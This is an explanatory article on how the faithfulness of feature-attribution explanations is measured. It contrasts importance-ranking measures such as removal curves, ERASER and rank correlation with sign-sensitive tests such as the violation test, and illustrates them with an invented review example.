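# Faithfulness of feature-attribution explanations: importance correlation and polarity consistency

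## Attribution scores, input removal and the meaning of faithfulness

Feature-attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input (a word in a review, say, or a patch of a photograph) for its effect on the model's output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with the highest-scoring words or regions in darker colour. A developer can use the map to check whether the model has picked up a spurious cue. In the United States, lenders who turn down an applicant must by law state their principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposal to pick those reasons with attribution scores. The scores are useful for such purposes only if they match what the model does. Researchers call that match faithfulness, and they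 disagree on how to measure it.

The usual test case is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For each class $c$ it computes a raw score $z_c$, the logit, and the softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A sentiment classifier with logits of 1.4 for "negative" and 1.0 for "positive" thus gives the two classes probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40.

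An attribution explains one number, written $s(x)$ for an input $x$. Shanklin and colleagues use the probability or the logit of the class that the model predicts, and hold that class fixed when the input changes. So if the model labels a review negative, $s$ is still the score for "negative" on an edited version that the model would label positive. The attribution is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one real number per feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add that a contribution is always relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or a row of all-zero word vectors. They argue that people assign blame the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause.

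### Five attribution methods

Using attention weights as an explanation takes no extra computation, because the model already computes them. An attention layer scores each word's vector with a small learned function, puts the scores through a softmax, and uses the resulting weights $\alpha_i$ to average the word vectors into one. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) describe all variants of attention as sharing nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A word with a weight of 0.4 contributes four times as much to the average as a word with a weight of 0.1, so it is natural to read the weights as measures of importance.

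Attention times gradient multiplies each weight by the rate at which the output changes as that weight grows:

$$\phi_i = \alpha_i \,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

The rate can be negative, which means more attention to the word would lower the score for the predicted class. Serrano and Smith compared ranking words by this product with ranking them by attention alone, to see whether the product would find smaller sets of words whose removal changes the model's decision.

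Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the input instead of the attention weight, $\phi_i = x_i\,\partial s/\partial x_i$. (A word enters the model as a vector, so the products for its components are summed.) *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) describes the intuition that the score combines how large the feature is with how sensitive the prediction is to it. Its weakness is that it uses the slope at only one point. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero, although the whole output depends on it.

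Integrated gradients, their own method, repairs this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the scores always add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". With completeness, a score of $-0.2$ means that the feature took 0.2 off the total, in the same units as the output.

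Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among the members of a team. Start with no features present and add them one by one in some order. Record how much the output changes when feature $i$ comes in, and average that change over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, this works out as

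$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, studied methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects. They proved that among these methods, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they thought desirable, one of which is that the effects add up to the output. They called the resulting scores SHAP values. Calculating these scores exactly is infeasible for an image with 10,000 pixels, so software estimates them by sampling.

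The survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that some attribution methods assign positive and negative scores and others only nonnegative ones. Of the five methods above, only raw attention is unsigned, meaning that it can't give a feature a score below zero.

On a linear model $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the last three methods nearly coincide. Each scores feature $i$ as $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and a reference value, which is zero for input times gradient, the baseline for integrated gradients and, if the features are independent, the average value for SHAP. On neural networks, which are nonlinear, the methods give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients credits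 $x_1$ with the entire output of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input is added, and either input can be second. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

Attribution methods also disagree widely in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Anyone using these scores therefore needs a way to tell which to believe.

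### Faithful and convincing explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model, and most later work cites this definition. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful and would convince nobody. An explanation that instead listed the words people say they would go by themselves would be as plausible as possible, but it would have no connection to the model.

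An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model actually made the prediction.

They also describe a fictional system to show that a useful explanation need not be faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, yet the highlights have no connection with how the model works.

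This definition is loose because nobody can write down the "reasoning process" of a neural network and compare an explanation with it. Lyu and colleagues find no consistent formal definition in the field, and researchers tend to define faithfulness through whichever test they run. Shanklin and colleagues use a more modest definition based on the model's behaviour, which can be observed: the extent to which an explanation accurately represents that behaviour on a particular input.

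Jacovi and Goldberg also objected that researchers treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it loses information, and there will always be an input on which it fails. They asked researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead.

### Removing a feature and watching the output

For ordinary models on ordinary data, there is no list of correct scores to grade an attribution against. People cannot supply one, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if they understood the model well enough to do so they would not need the explanation. The correct class labels of the data do not help either, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a label only records what the model should have answered.

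In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish between the features that determine the label in the world and the features that influence the model, whether or not they should. Either could be called "ground truth", but faithfulness concerns only the second. If a sentiment classifier has learned to treat the word "the" as a bad sign, a faithful attribution gives "the" a high score. Inspecting heatmaps by eye is therefore little help in judging faithfulness, because when the highlighted words look wrong, the error may lie in either the model or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably distinguish the two kinds of error.

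Datasets that researchers build themselves are partial exceptions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend a scheme first used on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, where one can redraw the same bird without its wings and see how the model's output changes. For text, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) note in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* that SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences, has no ground-truth importance. They therefore made pairs of sentences that differ by a single sentiment word or clause, so that the source of any change was known in advance.

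With natural data, evaluators fall back on a cruder version of the same idea. They take a feature out, run the model again and compare the two outputs. The difference is the removal effect of feature $i$:

$$\Delta_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$, and $s$ is still the score of the class that the model predicted on the full input. A positive removal effect means that removing the feature lowered the score, so the feature had supported the prediction. If the effect is negative, removal raised the score, and the feature had counted against the prediction.

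Measuring a model's output "without feature $i$" requires choosing how to remove the feature, because most models cannot accept an input with a missing part. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, try three ways of removing a word: deleting it, which shortens the text, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a neutral mask token. For a region of an image, the equivalent of the mask token is a vector of zeros. Each method can give a different removal effect, and each can produce an out-of-distribution input, one so unlike the training data that the model's response to it may mean little. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for both problems in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance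 and that the interventions be of a kind used in the model's training.

Removal effects can also differ from the scores that a good method should return. In the $\min(x_1,x_2)$ example, removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both removal effects are 1 and sum to twice the output. No attribution that satisfies completeness can match them exactly. Evaluators look for scores that agree with removal effects in order and direction.

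### An example review

Suppose a two-class classifier labels a restaurant review "negative" with probability 0.60. The review mixes praise and abuse and is modeled on a Yelp review that Liu and colleagues use, which contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Word removed | Probability of "negative" without it | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
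| good | 0.96 | −0.36 |
| service | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| horrible | 0.32 | +0.28 |
| garbage | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| food | 0.58 | +0.02 |

A positive effect means that a word supports the class "negative", whatever the word's tone. "Horrible" has a positive effect because without it the probability of that class would drop to 0.32 and the classifier would label the review positive. Removing "garbage" would also reverse the verdict, while removing "food" would hardly change the probability. "Good" has the largest effect and works against the verdict, since without it the classifier would be almost certain that the review is negative. "Service" also works against the verdict, but only weakly.

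### Size and sign

Liu and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation needs at least two properties. Importance correlation means that the magnitude of the scores reflects how much the features matter. Polarity consistency means that the sign of a score shows whether the feature contributes to the prediction or suppresses it. If the magnitudes are wrong, a reader studies words that barely affect the output and overlooks words that affect it more. If a sign is wrong, the reader may think a word contributed to the prediction when the word actually suppressed it.

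An attribution can have either property without the other. For the same review, with the words in the order of the table, scores of 0.36, 0.05, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.02 have exactly the right magnitudes, but they make "good" look like the main reason for a negative verdict. Scores of −0.02, −0.28, +0.05, +0.20 and +0.36 have the right sign on every word but rank the words in reverse order of importance, with "food" at the top.

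Xie and Al-Moubayed found a similar split in a real model and concluded that the two properties need separate evaluation. Instead of words, they worked with 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model. They changed each feature's activation and measured how far the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved. The SHAP scores came from a linear classifier trained on a full set of 32,768 such features. Across the 116 features, the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the measured effects and −0.054 with their signed values. The classifier's weights showed the reverse pattern, with correlations of 0.096 for size and 0.410 for signed values. These are weak correlations from one small model, so they are little evidence of how good SHAP is in general, but a single faithfulness score would have hidden the difference.

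Much of the earlier testing could not have detected a wrong sign. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance, the absolute value of a gradient and the total variation distance between the model's output probabilities with and without the word. Neither measure can be negative. With two classes, the second is the absolute value of the removal effect, so in the example review "good" would get 0.36 and "horrible" 0.28, even though removing them shifts the prediction in opposite directions.

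## The view that faithfulness means ranking features by importance

Jain and Wallace could leave out the sign because they asked only whether the words with large attention weights were the words that mattered. Many researchers judge attribution methods in general this way. They consider an attribution faithful if the features with the largest scores are the ones whose removal changes the output most.

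The main argument for this view is that it fits what people usually want from an explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a user who asks which features mattered and by how much. A lender has to name a few principal reasons for a refusal. A developer who suspects a spurious cue needs it to rank near the top, and can then edit the input to find out what it does. Missing the cue is worse than misreading its direction, because the developer will not investigate a word that the heatmap does not highlight. The direction is often obvious from the word itself, as with "horrible" in a negative review.

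Small effects also change sign easily. In the example review, removing "food" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.02. With a different mask token, the probability might rise by 0.02 instead. "Food" would still be the least important word, so a test of the ranking would give the same result despite the change in sign.

Finally, evaluators can test magnitude by removing many features at once, because removing them one at a time misses redundant evidence. If a review calls a meal both "awful" and "disgusting", removing either word alone may barely change the classifier's confidence. Removing the ten highest-ranked words together would show that the classifier depends on them, and it takes one run of the model instead of ten.

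### Removal curves for images

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a test for image classifiers. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by their heatmap scores. Then they overwrote the squares with random pixel values one after another, starting at the top of the ranking, and recorded the score of the originally predicted class after each step. If the heatmap has found the important squares, the class score should fall early. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

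$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x^{(0)})-s(x^{(k)})\big]\Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. Suppose the class score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in three steps. The drops are 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and their average is 0.5. A worse ranking of the same squares might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average drop of 0.3.

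Samek and colleagues ran 100 steps, which replaced 15.7% of each image, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They compared three kinds of heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which they had helped to develop, had the largest area on all three datasets. It passes the class score back through the network layer by layer so that the pixel scores add up to the output. Deconvolution, which also works backwards through the network but discards negative evidence, came second. A map of gradient sizes came last, and it did worse than a random order on one dataset of scenes.

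The winning method probably benefited from being the only one of the three that could give negative scores. The ranking runs from the highest score to the lowest, so a signed method can put the squares that count against the class at the end. An unsigned method may put them near the top, where removing them raises the class score and shrinks the area. Samek and colleagues attribute part of the winner's lead over deconvolution to the way it separates positive from negative evidence. Removal curves are therefore sensitive to direction, even though evaluators usually count them as tests of importance. But they are a weak check on negative scores, because a run that stops after 15.7% of the image may never reach them.

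Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, followed the curve over the whole image and added a second curve that runs the other way. In the deletion test they blank out pixels from the most to the least important. In the insertion test they start from a blurred copy and restore the pixels in the same order. The scores are the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 s(x_{-q})\,dq \qquad\qquad \text{Insertion}=\int_0^1 s(x_{+q})\,dq$$

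In these formulas, $x_{-q}$ is the image without the top-ranked fraction $q$ of its pixels, and $x_{+q}$ is the blurred copy with only that fraction restored. A good heatmap has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) takes a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognises the bird. This reading is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0, because a curve that slopes down gradually can have the same area.

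Deletion area and AOPC contain the same information when they use the same steps and replacement. In the three-step example, the starting score is 0.9 and the average height of the curve is 0.4, so the AOPC is the difference, 0.5. For any one image, the two measures rank heatmaps in the same order, so reporting both doesn't add a second test.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to keep people out of the evaluation. Earlier work had often checked whether a heatmap fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a heatmap that correctly highlights the road loses points in such a check. Removing the road and running the classifier again would show that the heatmap was right. (The salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, a later measure for images, makes similar comparisons between pairs of pixel groups.)

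### The 2019 dispute over attention

In 2019, researchers working on text debated whether attention weights measure importance and so explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace found no consistent correlation between the weights and either gradients or removal effects. They then looked for other weights that would leave the prediction alone, first by shuffling the original weights at random and then by searching for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than a small threshold $\epsilon$. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that both procedures found many alternative weights with similar outputs. Jain and Wallace argued that if a very different heatmap goes with the same prediction, it is hard to maintain that the original heatmap explains it.

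Serrano and Smith used removal more directly. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. If attention weights reflect importance, there should be many inputs where removing the largest weight flips the decision but removing the random one doesn't, and the reverse should almost never happen. They called the results "tentatively positive", but on many inputs neither removal flipped the decision, or the two had almost the same effect on the output.

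Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed only the attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, and proposed three further tests. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reviews the results. In one test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze all attention weights at the same value. If a model did just as well this way, it did not need attention, so finding alternative weights for it proved nothing about attention in general. In another, they retrained with different random seeds to measure how much attention varies by chance, and found that it varied little.

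Their remaining test took the attention weights of a trained model and fixed them inside a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The simpler network did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself, but did poorly with adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention as an explanation.

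The two sides were partly answering different questions. Jain and Wallace showed that a model could often make the same prediction with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. Containing this information is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a second network can benefit from weights that do not match the size of each word's effect in the first one.

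### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Jain and Wallace were also among the makers of a benchmark that gave text researchers a standard set of removal tests. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They called such passages rationales. A model can supply its own rationale, and two numbers then describe how faithful it is. With $R$ for the chosen set of words, $x_{\setminus R}$ for the text without them and $x_R$ for those words alone,

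$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R)$$

Suppose the probability of the predicted class is 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the rationale and 0.85 with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name. A rationale can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. In the review of the "awful" and "disgusting" meal, "awful" alone might be enough to produce the prediction, but removing it would barely lower the probability while "disgusting" is still there.

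To apply these measures to attribution scores, DeYoung and colleagues turn the scores into a rationale by taking the $k$ highest-scoring words, where $k$ is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. Because any single cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they also adapted the AOPC. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the drops:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R_k})\big]$$

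$R_k$ contains all words up to the $k$-th of these $|B| = 5$ cut-offs. For sufficiency they keep the same words instead of removing them. They compared attention, gradients and LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as scores. A random order of words was the baseline. These are the results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other:

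| Source of the ranking | Film reviews: comprehensiveness (high is good) | Film reviews: sufficiency (low is good) | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best in all four columns. It had an advantage because it learns its scores by perturbing the input, which is close to what the test does. Attention did well on film reviews, but on e-SNLI it barely beat a random order in comprehensiveness and was worse than random in sufficiency. Gradients beat attention on film reviews in comprehensiveness but did worse in sufficiency.

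The benchmark also shows that an explanation's faithfulness can differ greatly from its agreement with human judgment. In one task, a model must determine from a medical article whether a treatment had an effect. Attention agreed with the passages people had marked far better than the other methods did, scoring 0.506 out of 1 against 0.016 for gradients. But its comprehensiveness was −0.002, practically the same as for random words, while gradients scored 0.046. The model performed poorly on this task, so the small differences in comprehensiveness are hard to interpret. Still, attention highlighted the right passages without any sign that the model depended on them.

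### Correlation and infidelity

Removal curves use only the order of the scores. Other measures compare the numbers themselves with changes in the output.

Absolute rank correlation is the plainest expression of the importance view. Rank the features by $|\phi_i|$, rank them again by $|\Delta_i|$, the absolute removal effect, and write $r_i$ for the difference between a feature's two ranks. If there are no ties, Spearman's formula gives

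$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Jain and Wallace used a related measure, Kendall's $\tau$, which is based on how many pairs of words appear in the same order in both rankings.

The faithfulness estimate keeps the signs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, removed features one at a time and correlated the fall in the predicted class's probability with the features' scores:

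$$\operatorname{corr}_i\big(\phi_i,\ \Delta_i\big)$$

They tested the measure on networks of their own design, which compute a prediction as a sum of features times coefficients. Setting a coefficient to zero removes its feature cleanly, with no need for a replacement value. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure across 32 datasets and interprets a value of −1 as meaning that every feature rated as important in the explanation was actually unimportant. But an attribution with perfect magnitudes and every sign reversed also gets −1. One of the methods tested in the paper, feature ablation, scores each feature by removing it and measuring the change in the prediction. If the evaluator uses the same replacement value, these scores are the removal effects themselves, so the method gets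 a 1 by construction.

Faithfulness correlation extends this to groups of features. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a group size $k$, draw random subsets $S$ of that size, set their features to baseline values, and compute

$$\operatorname{corr}_{|S|=k}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\ \ s(x)-s(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

With $k=1$ and all features included, this is the faithfulness estimate. If the effects of features simply added up, the correlation over all subsets would be the same for every group size smaller than the whole input, so $k$ matters only because features interact. They interact in the example review, where removing "good" raises the probability of "negative" by 0.36 and removing "service" raises it by 0.05. Removing both cannot raise it by 0.41, because the probability would then be 1.01. The drawback is that evaluators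 can test only a sample of subsets, since an input with 100 features has about 17 trillion subsets of size 10. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate from a sample may be inaccurate.

Infidelity replaces the correlation with a squared error. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, wanted a measure that was easier to optimise and that allowed changes other than setting features to a fixed value. They draw a random perturbation $I$, a vector that records how much to subtract from each feature, and define

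$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The term $I^{\top}\phi$ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the bracket is the actual change. If each feature is present (1) or absent (0), the predicted change is the sum of the removed features' scores. For pixel values and other continuous inputs, $\phi$ has to give the effect per unit of change, as a gradient does. Scores that already include the size of the input, such as input times gradient, need converting first. For images, Yeh and colleagues advise removing whole squares, because when scattered pixels are removed, their neighbours still contain nearly all of the same information.

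They also proved that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbations. It consists of the effects of removing each feature when features are removed one at a time, the gradient when single features are changed by vanishingly small amounts, and the Shapley values when subsets of features are chosen at random in a particular way. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best.

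Infidelity compares actual amounts, so doubling all the scores changes the result. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) removes this dependence on scale by multiplying the scores by the factor $\beta$ that minimizes the error. Because $\beta$ can be negative, it changes sign when every score does, so the rescaled measure gives an attribution and its opposite the same error.

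The measures treat signs as follows:

| Measure | Attribution scores | Change in output | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rank correlation | absolute | absolute | high |
| Faithfulness estimate | signed | signed | high |
| Faithfulness correlation | signed, summed over a group | signed | high |
| Infidelity | signed, weighted by the perturbation | signed | low |
| Comprehensiveness | order only, usually from highest signed score | signed | high |
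| Sufficiency | order only, usually from highest signed score | signed | low |
| AOPC | order only, usually from highest signed score | signed | high |
| Deletion and insertion | order only, usually from highest signed score | none; uses the class probability itself | low for deletion, high for insertion |

Absolute rank correlation is the only one of them that ignores direction completely.

### Two attributions of the example review

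Suppose two methods produce these attributions for the example review:

| | good | service | horrible | garbage | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | −0.36 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Attribution A | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Attribution B | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

A could be a set of attention weights, since no score is negative and the scores sum to 1. It puts the words in the correct order of importance and gives "good" and "service" the wrong sign. B has every sign right, but it puts the words in the reverse order of importance. Three of the measures give these results:

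| Measure | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rank correlation | 1 | −1 | A |
| Signed Pearson correlation (the faithfulness estimate) | −0.32 | 0.45 | B |
| Mean squared error over single removals (infidelity) | 0.119 | 0.046 | B |

In the first row, B ranks "good" fifth instead of first and "food" first instead of fifth, and it swaps "horrible" and "service" between second and fourth place. The squared rank differences add up to 40, so $\rho = 1 - 240/120 = -1$. A has no rank differences.

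B scores better on the other two measures almost entirely because of the word "good". A predicts that removing it will lower the probability by 0.40, but the probability rises by 0.36. The error is 0.76, and its square makes up 97% of A's total squared error. If A's scores for "good" and "service" were negative but the same size, its Pearson correlation would rise from −0.32 to 0.998 and its mean squared error would fall from 0.119 to 0.0006. Its absolute rank correlation would stay at 1 because that measure ignores sign.

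An attribution that gave every word a score of zero, and so explained nothing, would have a mean squared error of 0.050. B is only slightly better, at 0.046, and A is much worse. With the rescaling factor $\beta$, the errors are 0.050 for A and 0.040 for B, but A needs a factor of −0.10, which reverses the sign of every score.

A high signed correlation does not guarantee correct signs either. Adding 0.40 to each removal effect gives scores of 0.04, 0.35, 0.68, 0.60 and 0.42. Their Pearson correlation with the removal effects is 1, because adding a constant does not change a correlation. But all five scores are positive, and "good" now looks irrelevant. The RISE method of Petsiuk and colleagues has a similar problem. It scores a pixel by the average class probability over the masked images in which that pixel is visible. An average of probabilities cannot be negative, so a pixel that counts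 against the class gets a low positive score.

Comprehensiveness adds another complication. With a rationale of one word, A selects "good" and gets −0.36, while B selects "food" and gets 0.02. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative value counter-intuitive if the chosen words were really the reason for the prediction. Now take an attribution that equals the removal effects. Ranked by signed score, it selects "horrible" and gets 0.28. Ranked by absolute score, it selects "good", correctly identifies the most influential word in the review, and gets −0.36. An evaluator who ranks by size and then expects the class score to fall has mixed two ideas of importance. (Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can also contradict one another for reasons unrelated to sign, as Shanklin and colleagues prove.)

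Which attribution is more useful depends on the reader's question. A is clearly better for showing which words to look at, since it picks out "good", "horrible" and "garbage". But if the question is why the review came out negative, A gives "good" as the main reason, a mistake that the violation test of Liu and colleagues is designed to catch. B gives "food", which has the right sign but hardly matters. Correct signs are of little use with a ranking like B's, as the importance view holds. But the argument for leaving out the sign depends on readers being able to supply it themselves, and a reader of A would have to guess that the top-scoring word counted against the negative prediction.

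### Agreement between attribution methods

As a shortcut, some researchers compare a new method's scores with those of an established method instead of measuring changes in the output. Jain and Wallace did this in half of their first experiment, where they compared attention with gradients, which are themselves an attribution method. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) note in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* that researchers in several later papers cited higher agreement with such methods as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

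Neely and colleagues measured agreement among attention and five attribution methods on two kinds of model: a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They trained three copies of each and explained 500 test examples per copy. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.87 for the recurrent network but 0.05 for DistilBERT. Two methods for approximating SHAP values had correlations of 0.81 and 0.04, although both are supposed to estimate the same quantity. If agreement with integrated gradients were a mark of faithfulness, DeepLIFT would count as faithful on the recurrent network but not on DistilBERT, and nobody could tell from the low correlation which of the two methods was at fault.

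Attribution methods can agree closely because they share a design. One of the two SHAP approximations builds on integrated gradients, and the correlation between the two on the recurrent network was 0.97. Methods can also share a mistake. A third attribution of the example review, with scores of 0.35, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, would have a rank correlation of 1 with A. In both, "good" would appear as the main reason for a negative verdict, and their agreement would make the error look better supported than it is.

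Low agreement does not prove a fault either. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the output of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ differently, and each division follows correctly from its own definition of a contribution. Rank correlation can also exaggerate disagreement, because it gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones. In an example from Neely and colleagues, six heatmaps of one sentence highlight roughly the same words, yet their average correlation is 0.01. Jain and Wallace had suggested that comparing only the top few words would reduce this noise, but later work found widespread disagreement among the top words too.

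The other half of Jain and Wallace's experiment, the comparison with removal effects, is better justified. Neely and colleagues count removal effects as one more attribution method, but unlike a gradient map, a removal effect directly measures what the model does when a word is missing. If attribution scores don't match the removal effects, they don't predict that particular change, whichever method produced them.

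Neely and colleagues recommend that people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. But that check measures plausibility, so it cannot show whether an explanation is faithful.

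## The view that the sign needs its own test

Liu and colleagues argue that readers should not have to guess the direction of a feature's effect. Their opening example is visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a photograph. They removed the 10% of image regions with the largest attention weights in a model called BUTD and measured how its confidence in the original answer changed. On many photographs the confidence rose, so the removed regions, taken together, had lowered the model's confidence in that answer. This happened even on photographs where the attention weights closely matched the measured importance of the regions.

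A measure of importance rightly gives such a heatmap a good score, because the highlighted regions did matter. Liu and colleagues therefore propose testing the sign separately, alongside the older measures.

### The violation test

For each input, the evaluator finds the feature with the largest absolute score, removes it, and compares the sign of its score with the sign of its removal effect:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i|\phi_i| \qquad\qquad \text{violation}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \phi_{i^*}\,\Delta_{i^*}<0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

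The product is negative only when the two signs are opposite. If removing the feature changes nothing, the product is zero and the attribution passes. Averaging the result over many inputs gives the violation rate, the share of inputs on which the top feature has the wrong sign. The rationale is that a method should at least get the sign right for the feature it ranks first.

The removal effect here is a change in the probability of the predicted class. (A feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability, as *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves.)

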